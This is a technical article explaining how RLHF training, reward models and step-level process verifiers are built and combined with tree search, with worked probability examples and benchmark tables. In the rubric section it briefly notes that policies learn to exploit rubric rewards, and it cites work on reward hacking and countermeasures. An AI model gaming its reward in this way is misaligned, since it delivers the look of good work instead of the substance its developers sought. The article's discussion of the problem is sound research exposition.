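# Combining RLHF training with step-level verified search during generation

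## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works, and where step checking can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare the model's whole answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm then adjusts the first model so that the second gives its answers higher scores. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions, and the method became widely known later that year with ChatGPT.

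Step-level verified search splits an answer into steps, which may be lines of reasoning, sentences or the single moves (tactics) of a formal proof, and checks each step while the answer is still unfinished. It extends the partial answers that pass and drops those that fail. A developer can use it together with RLHF, because RLHF changes the probabilities with which a model writes, while search changes how a program picks among the model's possible outputs. The RLHF procedure also has several places where step checks could go.

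In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), or to each possible next step, given the text so far. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Unlike the movement of a robot arm, this transition is deterministic and known in advance, so a program can try a continuation, return to the earlier text and try another, using only computing time. Board games share this property, and tree search has worked very well on them. Language is harder because it offers far more actions, which Sun and van der Schaar put on the order of a million, compared with a hundred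 in board games, and because a piece of text has no built-in score like the result of a game. They describe the reward in RLHF as sparse, because it arrives late, and noisy, because it comes from a model of people's opinions.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

InstructGPT is the best documented early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts, using the contractors' demonstrations of how to answer them. The resulting model was the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy of it was the *reference policy*, from which the trained policy must not drift too far. The team then sampled four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. When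 the team shuffled all these pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. The team therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

People often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert demonstration themselves (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). However, the resulting label is an opinion. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which had labellers pick the best of four texts, noted that such queries have no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the texts are similar.

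The *reward model* turns these opinions into a number. It takes a prompt $x$ and a whole answer $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ averaged over the collected pairs, with $r_w$ the score of the answer that the labeller preferred and $r_l$ the score of the other.

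If the reward model gives one answer 1.5 and another 0.5, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first is $\sigma(1.5-0.5)=\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is $-\ln 0.73\approx 0.31$. If the labeller prefers the second, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same figures, since the loss depends only on the difference. The loss therefore doesn't set a zero point, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores to make the human demonstrations average zero. If 73 out of 100 labellers prefer the first answer, the loss is smallest when the gap is 1. A large gap therefore means that nearly all labellers agreed on which answer was better, which can happen even when the difference between the answers is trivial.

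Labellers often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of labellers 77.3% of the time. To test the reward models, they split the labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. By that measure, a 2022 reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice did.

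A predictor can match a labeller's choices more often than another labeller does. If labellers judge independently, a predictor that always named the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen labeller between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across easy and hard pairs. Taking a majority vote removes some of the noise in individual judgements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. All these accuracies are for answers like the ones people compared, and they may not hold for the answers a policy writes after it has been trained to score highly.

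The procedure uses only judgements of whole answers. A labeller may prefer a solution because of one good line and despite two bad ones, but the comparison records only which solution the labeller preferred.

### Whole-answer reward models now

The reward model design that Ouyang and colleagues used is still common. They took a fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer and trained it to output a single number. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model because training at GPT-3's full 175 billion could be unstable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this type discriminative in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, and explain that its training loss depends on the available labels: Bradley–Terry loss for preferences, yes-or-no classification loss for answers marked right or wrong, and squared error for ratings on a scale.

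A *generative* reward model takes a prompt and one or two answers, writes a critique in plain language, and ends with a verdict or a score. In the direct comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected, generative models usually beat scalar ones built on the same base model in some reasoning settings, especially when the task was to pick the best of several answers. They are also slower, because they have to generate a critique for each score.

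Developers commonly train generative reward models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for naming the answer that people preferred. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this reward is flawed because a model choosing between only two verdicts can be right by luck or for a bad reason. For answer pairs with human critiques, they had a language model measure how well the machine's critique matched the human one. When the verdict was right, the critique was still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the models date from 2025 and a language model did the matching. These caveats are less likely to explain the contrast with mathematics, where the same test almost never found a right answer based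 on invalid reasoning, because a wrong derivation seldom gives the right number. When Wang and colleagues added a reward for critiques that resembled the human ones, the verdicts improved too.

A third design, rubric-based training, replaces the overall impression with a list of weighted criteria specific to each prompt. A language model judges whether the answer meets each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula, which adds the absolute weights of the desirable criteria that the answer meets and the undesirable ones that it avoids, then divides by the total absolute weight. For example, a medical question might have weights of 5 for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the dose and −2 for causing needless alarm. An answer that names the drug, omits the dose and avoids needless alarm scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If it also causes needless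 alarm, it scores 0.5.

Rubrics grew popular because many tasks have no *exact checker*, a program such as a proof assistant or a test suite that decides correctness by rule. They can also complement exact checkers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a case in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than either signal alone. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write the rubric and another to judge by it, and rewards both when the verdict matches a human preference, so it still relies on human comparison data. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares answers in pairs and adapts the criteria to each pair, under a set of general principles. Policies learn to exploit rubrics too, so *Rubric Dropout*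 (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at every training step.

A rubric scores an answer on separate criteria, and a generative reward model writes out reasons for its score. Both methods evaluate the finished answer and give it one overall score.

### Optimising the policy without losing the reference

With a reward model in hand, the training loop is short. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, describes it: the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters, over thousands or even millions of batches. The quantity to maximise is not the reward alone. For each prompt it is

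$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the policy writes. An answer that the policy writes ten times as often as the reference does contributes $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ to that average each time it occurs. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

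This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it into the objective turns the whole expression into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is $\pi^*$: the reference probability times the exponential of the reward over β.

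RLHF in its ideal form reweights the answers that the reference policy can already produce. One extra point of reward makes an answer $e^2\approx 7.4$ times more likely relative to other answers at β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times more likely at β = 0.1. An answer that has zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability after training, whatever its reward.

The formula is exact but can't be used directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids the sum by solving the equation for the reward. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels and they can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The other approach is to sample answers and improve the policy gradually, which raises the question of which parts of an answer deserve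 credit.

### A problem with three first steps

Suppose a problem has three possible first steps, A, B and C. The policy chooses them with probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and continuing on its own from each, it reaches a correct answer with probability 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, respectively. Its overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.42. The *advantage* of a step is its success rate minus the policy's average success rate from the same point, which here is 0.42.

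| First step | Chosen with probability | Then correct with probability | Advantage | Share of all correct answers | Share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.22 | 28.6% | 82.8% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.28 | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.48 | 21.4% | 1.7% |

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one (an *outcome reward*), and the policy writes one complete answer (a *rollout*) that turns out to be correct. Its first step was most likely B, then A, then C. A is the worst of the three steps and rarely leads to a correct answer, but the policy takes it so often that it still produces more correct answers than C. More than a quarter of correct answers start with A, and an algorithm that reinforces whatever preceded a reward will reinforce this mistake in all of them.

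The errors cancel over many rollouts, since A also precedes most of the failures. But telling from outcomes alone that C is better than B, with a gap of twice the standard error, takes about 160 answers from the policy, of which about 48 start with B and only 16 with C. This problem has only one fork, whereas in a forty-step solution a single number at the end has to score all forty steps, and luck at any later step makes the first harder to judge. Someone who could recognise A as a poor first step by reading the three options would need no rollouts.

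The success rates in the table depend on the current policy as well as on the steps. Under the KL-penalised solution with β = 0.2, overall success rises from 0.42 to 0.99, yet the ideal policy still starts with A 29% of the time. Within the A branch, it has shifted probability to the continuations that work, so A now leads to a correct answer 97% of the time. Real training may not come close to these figures. But a step can have a low success rate either because it is wrong or because the current policy rarely continues from it correctly, and an outcome reward cannot distinguish the two.

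### How two algorithms share out the credit

Most RLHF algorithms raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, lower it for the others, and limit how much the policy can change in one round. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) divide the new probability of an action by the old one and clip the ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further in the same round does not improve the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82, and the version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. Clipping keeps the policy near its previous version in each round, while the KL penalty in RLHF keeps it near the reference model throughout training.

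This algorithm, called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), computes advantages using a *value model*, a network that it trains alongside the policy. The value model predicts the reward expected from a partial answer if the current policy finishes it. In the example, a perfect value model would output 0.42 for the bare problem, and 0.2, 0.7 or 0.9 after step A, B or C. Before any reward arrives, and ignoring the KL penalty, the basic estimate of a step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. Step A therefore gets −0.22 at once, whatever happens later in that rollout. A perfect value model would solve the credit problem, but real ones are imprecise and need a lot of memory and computing. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, notes that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, and that a reward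 on the last token alone makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token.

*DeepSeekMath* drops the value model. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the paper's experiments, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Under an outcome reward, every token in the answer gets the same advantage. For example, a group of ten answers to the example problem might have six that start with A, one of them correct, three that start with B, two of them correct, and one that starts with C and is correct. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.49, so every token gets +1.22 in a correct answer and −0.82 in a wrong one. The bad first step in the correct answer through A therefore gets as much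 credit as the first step in the answer through C, while the wrong answer through B is penalised on every token, even though B is a better first step than A. The average advantage is −0.48 for answers through A, +0.54 for B and +1.22 for C. This ranks the three steps correctly, but C's average rests on a single sample. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it.

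### Choosing among answers, and searching among steps

A developer can also leave the policy's parameters alone and use more computation on each question. The simplest way is *best-of-N*, which samples N whole answers and keeps the one that scores highest. If an exact checker does the scoring, four samples raise success on the example problem from 42% to 89%. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, treat best-of-N as a policy in its own right and prove that its KL divergence from the reference is at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, a formula that earlier papers had quoted as an equality. This bound is 0.64 for N = 4 and only 5.9 for N = 1,000. The true divergence can be much lower. With two equally likely answers, one better than the other, it never exceeds $\log 2\approx 0.69$. The chance that the chosen answer beats a single ordinary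 sample is at most N/(N + 1), or 80% for N = 4. Beirami and colleagues also cite several studies in which best-of-N gained at least as much reward as KL-penalised reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. But best-of-N requires generating N answers to every question for as long as the model is in use, and many of them are wasted because on average six out of ten samples still begin with A.

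*Tree search* concentrates effort at the forks. It extends several partial answers, scores them and continues with the promising ones. The main variety, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), repeats four stages, which *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025) describes. *Selection* starts from the bare problem and, at each fork, follows the branch that looks best or that the search has barely explored. In versions guided by a neural network, such as the one in *Coloring Big Graphs with AlphaGoZero* (2019), it follows the branch with the highest sum of its average result so far and an exploration bonus, which is large for branches that the network considers likely and that have few visits. *Expansion* adds new steps where that path ends. *Simulation* estimates how good a new step is, either by finishing the answer and scoring it or by using a value model. *Backpropagation* carries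 the result back up the path and updates the averages: if two of three visits to B succeeded and a fourth fails, B's average drops from 0.67 to 0.5. When the budget runs out, the program chooses whichever first step has the most visits or the best average, two of the rules listed in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Tactical Maneuvering* (2020). On the example problem, the early visits would go mostly to A, which the policy favours, and then move to B and C as A's average settled near 0.2.

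The four stages need scores from a separate source. In a board game, that source is the rules, which determine the winner. Scoring a half-written answer requires either an exact checker, if one applies to unfinished work, or a learned *step verifier*, known as a process reward model (PRM), which developers train on labels for individual steps.

### Four places for a step check

Researchers hold four views on how to combine such checks with RLHF, and they differ over where to use the knowledge that A is a poor step. *Search at decoding* leaves training unchanged and uses a step verifier to steer the finished policy away from A each time it answers a question. *Step scores as rewards* uses the verifier during training instead, so that the policy is penalised at the step where it chooses A and later needs no help. *Search inside training* uses a tree search to find the answers through B and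 C, then trains the policy on them in the hope that it will learn to choose those steps unaided. *Outcome rewards only* samples enough complete answers, and checks their final results, for the policy to learn that answers through A score worse on average. This method needs no external search during training and no step verifier, which could be wrong.

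## How a verifier for single reasoning steps is built

A step verifier takes a problem and a partial answer and returns a number for the latest step. Depending on the verifier's training, the number may estimate whether the step is *correct*, how likely the partial answer is to lead to a correct final answer (its *value*), or whether the step made *progress* by raising that value. Process reward models (PRMs) of all three kinds exist, and they can rank the same steps differently.

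In the earlier example, the policy reached a correct answer with probability 0.2 after first step A, 0.7 after B and 0.9 after C. These probabilities don't show which steps are correct. Suppose A is a valid but clumsy substitution after which the policy usually makes a mistake, B contains an error that the policy often corrects later, and C is valid and neat. A verifier of correctness should rank A and C equally and B last, while a verifier of value should rank C first, then B, then A. Progress gives the same order as value here because all three steps start from the same success rate of 0.42. At later steps, the two orders can differ. If a step after A raises the success rate from 0.2 to 0.6 and a step after C lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, the step after C has the higher value, but only the step after A made progress.

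Tree search mostly needs value estimates to choose which partial answer to extend. Training needs something closer to progress, which is nearly the same as the advantage. Correctness matters to anyone who will rely on the reasoning itself. Real labels often mix these meanings. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) marked a step as an error if its reasoning was wrong or if the right answer couldn't be reached without revising it, so their error label combines correctness with value.

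### Marks made by people

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked each step of a GPT-4-based model's solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team trained its verifier only on the steps up to the first mistake in each solution.

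Labels on this scale are expensive, so the team mostly showed labellers solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, which meant each contained a mistake the verifier had missed. In a smaller simulation, where a large verifier supplied the labels instead of people, each label on solutions chosen this way was about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

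To test the verifier, the team sampled up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and kept the one the verifier scored highest. That solution was correct on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote, though these figures are now dated. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, which could explain part of the gap between them. But when the team trained small models on identical solutions, those trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every data size.

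Experts often disagree about where a solution to a hard problem first goes wrong. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), now the usual test for step verifiers, the Qwen team at Alibaba hired experts with doctoral-level mathematics to find the earliest error in solutions by twelve open models. The problems ranged from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH) to olympiad-level ones (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The experts hesitated so much over the hard problems that the team gave them reference solutions. Even then, the first three experts agreed on only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions in the final set. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions, mainly because no three of five experts agreed.

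In each of the 3,400 remaining cases, the verifier has to name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution sound. If it produces scores, the first step that scores below a threshold counts as its answer. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the exact first error and the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A verifier that accepted every solution would score zero because it would find no errors. A classifier that the Qwen team trained on PRM800K had accuracies of 29.8% and 86.1% on Omni-MATH, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 29.8 × 86.1 / (29.8 + 86.1) = 44.3.

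Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, the experts found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. In the test described earlier, Wang and colleagues almost never found a right answer based on invalid reasoning in mathematics. Harder problems and weaker models probably account for some of the gap, and the ProcessBench experts also counted missing justifications as errors when they affected a solution's validity.

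### Labels from rollouts

If the final answer is known, a program can label the steps, which takes computing time instead of human labour. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarises the standard method, Math-Shepherd, in which a model samples N continuations from a given step and the step's label is the fraction that reach the reference answer. At eight continuations per step, labelling a ten-step solution requires 80 continuations.

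With eight continuations, the fraction is a rough estimate of value. If the true success rate is $v$, the standard error with $N$ continuations is $\sqrt{v(1-v)/N}$. For step B that is $\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3/8}\approx 0.16$, so a typical estimate lies between 0.54 and 0.86. For step C it is 0.11. B would score as high as C or higher in about 24% of cases, although C's true success rate is 0.2 higher. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

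Many developers turn the fraction into a yes-or-no label by calling a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds. If step A were wrong, this rule would still pass it with probability $1-0.8^8\approx 83\%$, because the policy recovers from it one time in five. On hard problems, the rule can also reject correct steps. If the policy succeeds from a correct step only 5% of the time, the chance that all eight continuations fail and the step is marked wrong is $0.95^8\approx 66\%$.

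A month after ProcessBench, the Qwen team measured how much some training labels harm a verifier. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They tested each resulting verifier on ProcessBench and on best-of-8, where the verifier picks one of eight solutions and only the final answer counts.

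| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | Omni-MATH errors located | Sound Omni-MATH solutions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 4% | 95% |
| Rollouts, Qwen's own data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 12% | 54% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 22% | 95% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 30% | 86% |

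The verifier trained on human labels was the best at locating errors, even though its training data had the fewest solutions and covered only MATH problems. The one trained on Qwen's own rollout labels scored highest of the verifiers in best-of-8. This reversal makes sense when a step's value is distinguished from its correctness, because best-of-8 doesn't penalise a verifier for approving a flawed solution with the right answer, and training on rollout labels encourages a verifier to do so. None of the four verifiers beat a plain majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The verifier trained on Qwen's rollouts also rejected nearly half of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, as one would expect if many correct steps on hard problems had been labelled "wrong".

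Zhang and colleagues got better results from rollouts by combining them with a language model judge. They kept a solution only if both methods located the first error in the same place. This filter kept about 40% of the data, and a verifier trained on what remained located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. On filtered data, yes-or-no labels worked clearly better than fractions, and the best threshold was the most lenient, which counted a step as correct if at least one of eight rollouts succeeded. With a larger filtered set, their 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and their 72-billion-parameter one scored 78.3.

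### Labels from a judge, or from the outcome alone

A language model can label the steps by reading the solution once, which removes the need to generate many continuations, but the labels are then about as good as the model's judgment. In the table above, the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, and the resulting verifier was lenient. It accepted 95% of error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located only 22% of the errors. Outside mathematics, *PRO-Step* (2026) used QwQ-32B to label the steps of a system that searches for documents and answers questions from them, and people agreed with 84% of the labels. When Claude Opus 4.7 re-marked 500 samples by the same rules, it agreed with the original labels most often on whether an answer was correct and whether a search was useful. Only a tenth of that audit covered pure reasoning steps.

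ImplicitPRM, a method from Yuan and colleagues, does without step labels altogether. It builds on the relation behind DPO, in which a policy's log-probability ratio to the reference policy acts as a reward. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi(s_t\mid x,s_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t\mid x,s_{<t})}.$$

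Training raises the total for answers marked right and lowers it for answers marked wrong. After training, each term is used as its step's score. With β = 0.5, a step scores 0.5 × ln 2 ≈ 0.35 if the trained model assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does, and −0.35 if it assigns half.

The labels take almost no effort to obtain, but the training loss depends only on the sum of an answer's step scores. An answer with step scores of 0.35 and −0.35 has the same loss as one with two zeros, so if a step's score matches whether the step is correct, that is a by-product of training. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained an ImplicitPRM on 197,000 solutions using Qwen3-4B, a recent 4-billion-parameter model. It scored 41.5 on ProcessBench, while the same base model scored 63.8 when prompted to look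 for errors. Even SCAN, a denoised version of rollout labelling, scored only 61.7 with that base. PRIME, a method for rewarding steps during training, keeps updating an implicit verifier of this kind on the policy's latest rollouts.

### What an exact checker can certify

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by its rules. An accepted proof proves the formal statement, but that statement may not mean the same as the accompanying English sentence. Lean also does not estimate how useful a step is, and a valid tactic can leave the prover with a goal that it cannot prove.

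Most mathematical reasoning is in ordinary language, which Lean can't check directly. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to label such reasoning by pairing each English step with a formal one. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote both versions of each proof without seeing any output from Lean. Lean then checked the formal version. The English steps before the first failure got the label "correct", and the failing step and all later steps got "incorrect". A second model read the error message and decided whether the mathematics had failed or only the code. This produced 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps, with no human annotation.

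Labels of this kind are much more reliable when a step passes than when it fails. In a blind audit of the unfiltered data, Claude Opus 5, acting as the judge, disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Many false alarms were failures of the formal code, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction, and the judge considered between 77% and 93% of those steps sound. The team removed all proofs whose first failure was of this kind. In each of the two largest classes of failure that remained, the judge still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound, though a judge model can also be wrong.

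With the same base model and number of training updates, a verifier trained on these noisy labels still got every step label right for 74.7% of held-out proofs, compared with 60.3% for one trained on PRM800K. It also did better on three outside tests but worse on ProcessBench, where it scored 74.9 against 83.0. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, whereas Lean stops at any gap, so ProcessBench and the held-out proofs apply partly different standards.

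In programming, the usual exact checker is a suite of unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Passing shows only that the code works on those inputs, and an unfinished function usually won't run. Type checks can work on unfinished code. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a check for each step from the declared types of the operation, which needs no step labels and can cover every case when the property is structural. However, code of the right type can still compute the wrong thing. For the reasoning behind a program, developers fall back on learned verifiers. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trained one to judge the reasoning steps of a model that writes tests to expose bugs, and its verdict matched human-checked labels on 77% of steps.

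### One score for a whole answer

To choose among finished answers, a program has to combine the step scores into one number. The usual choices are the minimum, the product and the last score, and all three can pick a different winner:

| Answer | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90, six times | **0.90** | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.75, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.75 | **0.70** | 0.95 |
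| R | 0.40, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.36 | **0.99** |

Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, which is the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are. The product penalises long answers because small chances of error add up to a large one, as six of them do in P. The minimum is the score of the weakest step, regardless of the answer's length.

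Neither the product nor the minimum makes sense for value scores. If the value of a partial answer climbs from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.95, the policy has recovered from a bad start, and the low early scores are irrelevant to the finished answer. Multiplying the three scores gives 0.11, which is not a useful probability. The last score already takes the whole answer into account. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in best-of-8 tests. The last score worked best for verifiers trained on rollouts, while the product or minimum worked best for those trained on human or judge labels.

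In four open verifiers, the lowest score fell on the final step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Those verifiers were working largely as outcome reward models, even though they scored each step.

### Verifiers that reason before they judge

The verifiers so far are mostly classifiers, which read the text once and output a score for each step. Others are generative, like the reward models that write a critique first. GenPRM (2025), for example, writes reasoning or code to test a step before scoring it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual way to turn such a verdict into a number, $e^{q_{\text{yes}}}/(e^{q_{\text{yes}}}+e^{q_{\text{no}}})$, where $q_{\text{yes}}$ and $q_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no".

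GenPRM was trained on checks written by a large reasoning model and filtered with rollouts. TIPS, a method by Fan and colleagues, needs neither such checks nor rollouts. Its verifier reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and then predicts whether the solution is correct. The reward depends only on that prediction. If the model can't predict correctness without reasoning, and if the steps determine the outcome, then a good prediction requires reasoning that contains information about the steps, and reinforcement learning favours such reasoning. With 3,200 solutions, TIPS raised one version of Qwen3-4B from 63.8 to 77.7 on ProcessBench, and a version built for long reasoning from 60.3 to 85.2. When the first version had to give labels without reasoning, training added 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

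By this argument, the method should also struggle on tasks for agents (models that act through tools over many turns), where a run can fail because the agent left something out and there is no single wrong step to find. The gains on those tasks were 2.5 to 5.4 points. The method also had trouble with a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its step labels got worse, apparently because it had learned a shortcut to the verdict.

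The table compares ProcessBench scores for several designs. The tests used different prompts, so gaps of a few points mean little.

| Verifier | Reasons first | Step labels from | F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitPRM, Qwen3-4B | no | outcomes only | 41.5 | Fan and colleagues |
| PRM800K classifier, 7B | no | people | 56.5 | Fan and colleagues |
| GenPRM-32B | yes | rollouts and a stronger model | 77.6 | Fan and colleagues |
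| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | no | rollouts and a judge | 78.3 | Fan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | yes | none | 79.8 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| PRM800K verifier, Qwen3-4B | yes | people | 83.0 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | yes | none | 84.7 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B | yes | outcomes only | 85.2 | Fan and colleagues |
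| o1-mini (2024), prompted | yes | none | 87.9 | Fan and colleagues |

A classifier trained on PRM800K scores 56.5, while a smaller, newer model that was trained on the same dataset and reasons before judging scores 83.0. The newer model already scored 74.3 before training on PRM800K, so a better base model and the reasoning account for most of the difference.

The top score is also odd, because OpenAI's o1-mini dates from 2024 and much stronger models from 2026 don't beat it. Either the prompts for the newer models were worse, or the remaining errors come less from mathematical ability than from disagreement about what counts as the first mistake. ProcessBench probably no longer separates the best verifiers well. On Hard2Verify, another of the tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, Fable 5.1 scored 86.0 and their own 4-billion-parameter verifier scored 72.8. The PRM800K verifier, which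 had nearly matched Fable 5.1 on ProcessBench, scored only 63.1.

Another recent design, *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), gives the verifier the steps that follow the one being scored, along with the verifier's own earlier verdicts. Reasoning models often try an idea that fails and then backtrack, and a verifier that has only the text so far may mark the detour as the first error. With the later steps, the verifier misplaced the first error in 15.7% of cases instead of 37.6%. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 74.3 on ProcessBench, level with GenPRM's 7-billion-parameter version. The later steps are already available in a finished solution, but during a search the program has to complete every candidate before it can score the step, which brings back much of the computation that rollouts require.

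### Hidden states and general yes-or-no models

Reasoning before judging makes verifiers slower, and some developers have built verifiers that skip the reasoning. At each token a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, which carry some information about whether the answer is right. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) feeds the hidden states from the end of each step to a small network with about two million parameters. The network learns only from outcomes, by ranking correct answers above incorrect ones to the same problem.

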